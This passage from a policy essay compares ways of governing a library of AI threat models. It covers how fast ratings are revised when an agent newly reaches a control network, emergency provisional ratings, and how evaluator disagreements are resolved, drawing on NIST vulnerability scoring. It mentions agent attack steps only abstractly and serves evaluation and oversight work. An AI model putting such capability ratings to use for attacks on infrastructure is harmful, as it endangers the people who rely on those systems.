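A divided library should have one office that receives every objection, names the responsible body within three days and takes over the case if that body doesn't answer. With that office, the library would probably handle disputes better than a single custodian, because the people who wrote the disputed entry wouldn't be paid by the developer or grade the developer's agent.

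### If a new capability appears between revisions

In March 2027 an evaluator finds that a new agent reaches the control network in eight of ten runs. A single custodian's editors could publish a higher rating for step 3 in two weeks. Publishing it under the divided arrangement would take three weeks, including the handover.

The difference grows if the agent succeeds every time, because somebody then has to build a harder network to measure further progress. A single custodian would take 11 weeks to build it, run it and revise the rating. In the divided arrangement, three handovers would raise that to 14 weeks. METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, or about 13 weeks, falls between the two.

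When harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would let whoever is quickest develop one. The library could adopt a similar emergency rule. An evaluator could publish a provisional rating immediately, and it would lapse after 30 days unless the specification body confirmed it. The evaluator could therefore change an entry temporarily, but couldn't change the attacker it describes or make the rating permanent.

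Division has one advantage here, because evaluators who don't write the entries have no reason to protect an old rating. A custodian's own testers might hesitate to show that their colleagues had underestimated an attack.

### When two bodies publish different ratings

Two evaluators may test the same agent and get different results, such as a 30% and a 60% chance of success at step 3. Jackson and colleagues consider such differences useful because they show which assumptions matter. Testers should still start with steps 3 and 4 if both evaluators agree that AI helps most there. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a launch needs a rule for choosing between the figures, and the cautious choice would be 60%.

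Severity scores for software flaws show how such disagreements arise. NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, has often published its own score alongside the one from a numbering authority. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies eight recurring reasons why the scores differ, based on feedback from the database's staff, six numbering authorities and seven other experts. One is that NIST's analysts may lack technical details that the authority has. Scores from some authorities often match NIST's because those authorities publish their reasoning. Evaluators for a library should also publish their reasoning.

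A second opinion can also disappear when the people giving it get too busy. Submissions to NIST's database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Its staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Even so, NIST (2026) acknowledged in April 2026 that it had been unable to clear a backlog that began in early 2024, and moved the older records into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own score where a numbering authority had already given one (The Hacker News, 2026), so for many flaws the only score may now come from the company that made the software.

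A threat-model library would have far fewer entries than a database of software flaws, but a month-long trial takes much more work than scoring a flaw. The common fund should therefore set aside money to test the most dangerous entries a second time. Otherwise, a busy evaluator might accept a developer's own result for the utility attack.
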